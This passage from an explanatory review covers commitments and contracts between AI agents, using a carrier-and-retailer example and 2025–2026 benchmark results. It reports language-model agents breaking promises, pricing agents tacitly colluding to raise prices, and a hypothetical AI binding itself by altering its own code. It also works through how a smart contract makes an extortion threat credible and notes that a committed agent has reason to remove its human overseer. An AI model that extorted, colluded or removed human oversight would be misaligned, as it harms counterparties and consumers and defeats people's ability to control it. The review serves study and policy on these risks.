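Misreadings by the judge could also have contributed. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among 1,155 moves that the judge approved. That check doesn't measure how often the judge refused a move that the contract covered, a mistake that would do more harm to a player that had planned its route around the contract.

Under a third type of contract, a player who reached the goal owed the other player points. This gave each player a reason to help the other but didn't guarantee the help. The combined score hardly changed, at 0.78, and the players still broke 30% of their promises about chips.

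For the database request, the results support writing clause 2 or 3 as a list of exact conditions and having both agents confirm the list. They don't show that longer documents in ordinary language would fail, because the agents in CT-Bench had only a short negotiation to refer to.

### Who gains when one side is stronger

On half of CT-Bench's 80 boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The coded contracts mainly benefited the weaker player, whose average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's score didn't change significantly. The stronger player could have demanded more in return for its chips. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models found this difficult because they had to work out the terms and a new route at the same time, so they often settled for an even split. In 49% of these contracts, both players agreed to provide chips for the same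 number of squares.

The models bargained harder when the contract was about points. On 39% of the uneven boards, only one player was promised points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the weaker player agreed to hand over 18 points for reaching the goal and receive none in return.

When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position and chips, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they could not. A retailer could similarly lose money if its order database shows a carrier how urgently it needs deliveries, even if the carrier keeps every clause of the resulting contract.

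These results come from models released in 2025, and most of the comparisons use a single run per board. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the ranking of its contracts stayed the same. The prompts told each agent the best route for both players, so the agents had less to work out than a carrier and a retailer would.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation compared

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. They paired six models in every combination and had them play four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

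In this experiment, a contract sets payments between the players based on their actions. Suppose a lone defector must pay the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, as it is with any payment above 1.

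A mediator is a program with a published plan that acts for the players who delegate to it. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate, but defect on behalf of the one who delegates if the other doesn't. For both contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on which one to use.

In the other versions, agents either played repeatedly with the same partner or met a new partner each round and saw its record. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the agents achieved. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which the models that earn more become more common.

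| Arrangement | Average across all pairings | After more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including records of past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, the fuller reputation system, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation among rational players. Mutual defection remains possible under each, so the theory doesn't predict which will work best in practice.

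Reputation did poorly partly because the models made little use of good records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. If a retailer's agent behaves this way, a carrier can't count on a clean history to win its trust. The retailer could correct this with a fixed rule, such as accepting a smaller deposit from carriers with long records.

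Contracts produced the largest total gain, but some models received much more of it than others. On a scale where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Models could earn more than 1 through payments under the contracts. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games, though this usually stopped mattering once the models that occasionally defected became rare.

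It is unclear whether newer models would need contracts less. GPT-6.1 Sol's results suggest that stronger models make fewer promises they can't keep. But in CoopEval's games without any support for cooperation, the newer models almost always defected, and only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most games. The prompt told every model to maximise its own points, so the newer models may have defected because better reasoning made them better at following that instruction.

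### Enforcement in the laboratory and outside it

The contracts in CT-Bench and CoopEval worked because the experimenters' software carried them out. No player could take back a chip, hide an action or refuse to pay. A carrier and a retailer would have to build this enforcement themselves, for example with an escrow, and it would cover only the clauses whose breach someone can detect. The benchmark *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a game closer to their situation, in which each side posts a deposit, which it loses if it breaches.

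Enforcement can also fail if the parties are free to renegotiate. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies a hold-up, in which an investor spends money making a product more valuable to a buyer, who can then demand a lower price. An option contract fixes a price in advance. In an earlier experiment with people, such contracts encouraged investment even though the parties could renegotiate them. Between two AI agents, the renegotiable option didn't protect the investment.

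An option that ruled out renegotiation protected the investor in every game. The price had to be above both the production cost and the product's value without the investment, but below its value with the investment. At such a price, the buyer gains from the purchase only if the investor has invested, and the investor covers its production cost. A fixed fee may therefore offer little protection to a carrier about to book extra vans unless the retailer's agent has also given up the power to renegotiate the fee.

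## How commitments can do harm

Anything that makes a promise believable can make a threat believable too. An agent that has posted a deposit loses it by going back on its word, whether it promised to deliver parcels or threatened to hurt someone.

### An extortion example

Suppose the carrier's agent still has the retailer's address list after the deliveries and demands 1,000 euros not to publish it. Publication would cost the retailer 4,000 euros in compensation and lost customers, and the carrier 500 euros in lost business. If the retailer's agent refuses, publishing only makes the carrier worse off. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) treats this as a general weakness of threats.

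Now suppose the carrier locks 600 euros in a smart contract that destroys the money if, by midnight, the retailer hasn't paid and the carrier hasn't published the list. If the retailer refuses to pay, publishing costs the carrier 500 euros and keeping quiet costs it 600, so it will publish. A retailer's agent that can read the contract does better to pay 1,000 euros than to lose 4,000.

The carrier also has to convince the retailer that it won't make a second demand later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes this point about ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Hardware that proves an agent has deleted its data would help an extortionist in the same way.

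Leskelä suggests in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that threats may still be harder to make credible than offers to cooperate, because many ways of proving one's intentions need the other side's help. A kidnapper can't get an enforceable contract to kill the hostages, and the victim's family has no reason to help the kidnapper prove that the threat is sincere. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices. The 600-euro contract is one of these, and anyone can read it on a public blockchain.

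### When refusing to pay works

If the carrier knows that the retailer's agent refuses such demands, it has no reason to make one. The agent doesn't even have to refuse every time. If it refuses with probability r, the threat earns the carrier on average

1,000(1 − r) − 500r = 1,000 − 1,500r

This is negative once r is above two thirds. The policy is hard to stick to when a threat does arrive, because paying then does the victim less harm than refusing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that decision theorists commonly list blackmail among the situations in which it would be better to be irrational. But giving in also harms the victim later by encouraging others to try the same thing, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes this as the strongest effect on the victim.

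A policy of refusal doesn't protect a retailer if the carrier learns of it only after locking its 600 euros, because the carrier will then publish the list. Refusal also fails if the carrier would gain by carrying out the threat, for instance because a marketing firm offers 2,000 euros for the list.

Threats against a group are harder to resist. *Blackmail, continued* gives the example of US prosecutors who bring extra charges so that defendants will accept a lesser one. To keep the threat credible, they occasionally have to go to trial against someone who refuses. Similarly, a carrier that threatens 20 retailers can afford to lose 500 euros by publishing one list if this persuades the other 19 to pay 1,000 each. A retailer that announces its refusal may just lead the carrier to choose its list to publish. If all 20 refused, the carrier would earn nothing, but each would need to trust the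 others to keep refusing.

### Smart contracts that act on other contracts

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies games in which players can deploy smart contracts one after another before play begins. It represents the game as a tree of possible moves, and a contract removes some of its owner's later branches. With one contract, this is the leader-follower game described earlier. With two, the first player's contract can depend on the second player's, so it can punish the second player for committing to the wrong strategy. Going first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy a contract that commits it to nothing.

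Their main result concerns how hard it is to compute what rational players will do. With two contracts and players who can see all earlier moves, an algorithm finds the answer in time proportional to the number of positions in the game tree multiplied by the number of possible endings. In general, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Particular games may still be easy, but an agent that joins a large one may be unable to tell whether another player's contract will trap it.

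Even a simple escrow can be vulnerable to a commitment by the seller. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyses an escrow for selling digital goods. Suppose a file is worth 1,000 euros to the buyer, the price is 600, and each side deposits 300. A buyer that accepts the right file gets its deposit back and gains 400 euros overall. A buyer that wrongly rejects it still pays and loses the deposit, so it gains only 100. The seller can commit to withholding the right file unless the buyer first commits to rejecting it. The buyer agrees because gaining 100 euros is better than no deal.

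The seller earns the same either way, so this attack appeals only to a seller that wants to hurt the buyer. The attack also requires a buyer that can bind itself, because otherwise the seller has nothing to attach its condition to. Landis and Schwartzbach show that a similar escrow, in which an outside judge settles disputes, resists such attacks.

### The race to commit first

If going first is an advantage, agents have a reason to hurry. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose two carriers' agents want the same loading bay at nine o'clock:

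| | Second carrier yields | Second carrier stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| First carrier yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First carrier stands firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that visibly binds itself to stand firm gets 5, because the other agent then does better to yield and get 1 than to stand firm and get 0. Suppose both try to bind themselves first. With probability p, both succeed before either sees what the other has done, and each gets 0. Otherwise one binds itself first and the other yields, and if they are equally fast, each gets an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Each agent's expected payoff is therefore 3(1 − p), which is less than the 3 each would get if both yielded.

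The two agents may race anyway. Racing earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if its rival would yield, and 3(1 − p) instead of 1 if its rival also races, which is better when p is below two thirds. In that range the race is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. If p is one half, both agents race and get 1.5 each on average.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could face this pressure on a much larger scale. In this argument, agents that care only about the consequences of their actions threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to threats that others have already made credible. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitments, which means committing while it still knows little.

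Two agents can end up in conflict this way even if both want to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but use different formulas for a fair split. Suppose two carriers are dividing 120 delivery jobs, and one can handle all of them but the other only 80. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives each carrier 60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the larger carrier gets 72 and the smaller 48. If each carrier has bound itself to the formula that favours it, together they demand 132 jobs, and each regards the other as the bully.

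One objection is that capable agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before they have time to think. Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that software can bind itself more easily than people can, by altering its own code, and that a powerful AI system might worry less about retaliation or its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious. The problem seems less pressing for two carriers that share a legal system and expect to meet at the same loading bay tomorrow than for agents with no authority above them.

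### Conditional commitments and waiting

In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead demand 60% only if the other hasn't made an incompatible demand. But if one agent can see that the other will back down, it has a reason to demand more, so both may prefer to make their demands unconditional. At the loading bay, an agent that stands firm unless its rival has bound itself avoids the crash, but it gets only 1 against a rival that binds itself unconditionally.

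The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues avoid this weakness because each device responds to the other. Both must be in place before either acts. A neutral server could arrange this by collecting both agents' commitments and opening them together, but it can't help if one agent has already bound itself elsewhere.

Waiting gives an agent time to find out what the other side considers fair. Kokotajlo accepts that agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing earlier. In the loading-bay game, the agent that waits while its rival races gets a payoff of 1.

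*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that an agent not simulate its rival until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and now claims only that the scheme can stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

In the example of the 120 jobs, the smaller carrier demands 60 and the larger demands 72, so their demands overlap by 12. One way to limit the damage might be for each carrier to give up two jobs for every job in dispute. The smaller would then get 60 − 24 = 36 jobs and the larger 72 − 24 = 48, which is a poor result but much better than a fight that leaves all 120 undone. The penalty has to be more than one job per disputed job, because otherwise a carrier loses nothing by asking for too much. Safe Pareto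 improvements also reduce the damage from a clash without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair.

### Cartels

Commitments can also harm people who take no part in them. Suppose two carriers would both gain from keeping prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. They face a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one in the database request, but here the retailer pays higher prices if they cooperate. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) points out that courts don't enforce cartel agreements, so the members need some other way to punish cheating.

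Carriers can sustain a cartel much more easily if they can verify each other's prices. With the same payoffs as in the database request and no false findings, the earlier condition for repeated dealings implies that honouring the cartel is at least as profitable as undercutting it when the chance of another round is at least 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance of detecting undercutting. Carriers that notice only one secret discount in five must therefore expect an average of at least six rounds for the cartel to hold, compared with two if their agents can verify every price.

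Cartels could also use smart contracts to punish members who break the agreed price. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes Thibault Schrepel's argument that a contract could record any sale at the wrong price and penalise the seller automatically, under rules that no cartel member can change. A seller could still undercut the others by paying a rebate in cash, which the contract would not record.

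Sellers may be able to keep prices high without an agreement. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, model two sellers whose pricing programs react quickly to each other but stay fixed for a while, which makes each program a temporary commitment. Suppose the first seller's program always charges the low price. The second seller can copy whatever the first charges without losing any profit for now. When the first seller next revises its program, its best choice is to copy too and start at the high price. Always competing is therefore not an equilibrium, although it is one in ordinary repeated games. In every equilibrium of the kind they study, both sellers earn more than they would by competing. When they allow more complicated strategies, some equilibria involve conflict instead.

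### Do pricing agents collude?

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly, without telling them to collude. Two agents that aimed for long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The difference fell to 10% when one of them aimed only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data, which fits the argument about verifying prices. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, but 3% above it with five.

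*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found much stronger effects in some markets with four sellers. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%. DeepSeek agents captured 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level.

High prices don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied running markets, forced one agent in each copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behavior with that in the original market. Only one of nine language-model agents without special training punished the cut. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. But some small models learned to match price cuts after training against a rival that cheated.

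This suggests that the high prices come more from habit than from strategy, and may be easier to disrupt. A commitment such as a contract that automatically punished undercutting would supply the enforcement that most of these agents lack. None of the three experiments gave the agents such a contract.

Buyers can collude too. Users of a blockchain bid for space in its next block of transactions. Landis and Schwartzbach show that one user can deploy a contract that secures that user a place for almost nothing and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. The users gain as a group, and the operators who process the transactions lose income.

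### Being stuck with a bad promise

A commitment can also hurt the agent that makes it. Suppose the carrier binds itself to deliver parcels to an island for a month at 5 euros each. Each delivery is worth 6 euros to the retailer and normally costs the carrier 4. Then a ferry strike raises the cost to 9. The carrier now loses 4 euros on every parcel, while the retailer gains 1. Both would be better off if the carrier paid the retailer between 1 and 4 euros a parcel to cancel, but if the contract can't be changed, the deliveries will continue.

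Hammond and colleagues warn that others can adapt to an inflexible promise and exploit it. Their lighter example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of unlimited shrimp has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

A contract can also be unfair from the start. Suppose the carrier's agent drafts a clause under which the retailer forfeits 5,000 euros if its database is unavailable for more than a minute, knowing that the database restarts every night. A court might refuse to enforce this penalty, but a smart contract would collect it automatically. The side with the weaker agent is more likely to agree to such a clause.

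### Release, expiry and renegotiation

Letting the retailer release the carrier from its promise makes the promise only slightly less credible, because the retailer will do so only when it benefits. But the power to refuse also gives the retailer bargaining power. During the ferry strike, it could charge the carrier almost 4 euros a parcel for its consent.

An expiry date limits how long a bad promise lasts. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract ends after 30 days and refunds any money still in escrow. But the other side can't rely on anything after that date, so a retailer, for example, won't rebuild its warehouse around a carrier whose price guarantee runs out in a month.

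Renegotiation can deal with events that nobody foresaw, and Hammond and colleagues recommend research on agents that can renegotiate fairly and openly. But it weakens the commitment's credibility more than release does if the carrier can insist on new terms whenever it reports higher costs, because the carrier could exaggerate a strike or invent one. The retailer would need independent evidence of the costs, or a judge to decide whether circumstances had changed.

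A fixed exit fee avoids that argument. If the carrier can leave by covering the retailer's loss of 1 euro a parcel, it will leave only when a delivery costs more than 6 euros. Above that cost, delivering is no longer worthwhile for the two companies together. The promise then means "deliver or pay", and the retailer gets 1 euro a parcel either way. A fee would be dangerous for clause 4, because a carrier could treat it as the price of selling the addresses.

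### Limiting what agents can enforce

Leskelä suggests that a shared system for verifying commitments could exclude extortion, and that this would benefit its users on average. But extortion is hard to define. "Pay me or I'll stop delivering" is ordinary business, while "pay me or I'll publish your list" isn't. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems go to war over where to draw such a line.

One possible safeguard is to allow only commitments that the target can cancel at any time. The retailer would let the carrier's promise stand but cancel a threat immediately. However, an extortionist could avoid this rule by using a public blockchain, where nobody has to approve a contract. The rule would also allow cartels, since each carrier wants the other's promise about prices to stand and the retailer has no say.

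Hammond and colleagues propose deciding which kinds of commitment agents may make and in which fields, and keeping people involved where the stakes are high. They cite Perimeter, a Soviet system built to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. A person who can step in may prevent a disaster, but also makes the commitment less credible, which gives whoever makes it a reason to remove that person. Human control can also fail. In 2003, the operators of an automated US missile defence system had a minute to override it but trusted it and let it shoot down a British plane.

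Hammond and colleagues also favour identifiers and reputation systems, which may help honest agents more than extortionists. An agent that wants a reputation for carrying out threats has to carry them out to its own detriment and then escape punishment.

Regulators could act against cartels by restricting the exchange of price data, as Keppo and colleagues discuss in connection with a US Justice Department case against the software company RealPage. Such a rule would have to be narrow, because honest carriers also need to show others what they have done. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. Lee's results suggest that testing each model against copies of itself wouldn't be enough. Adding Gemini agents to a market tended to raise prices, but the Gemini agents earned less than the Claude and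 DeepSeek agents that slightly undercut them. A regulator that penalised only the agent that led the price increase would miss the companies that profited most.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such instructions. Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a ban written into the prompt didn't reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.
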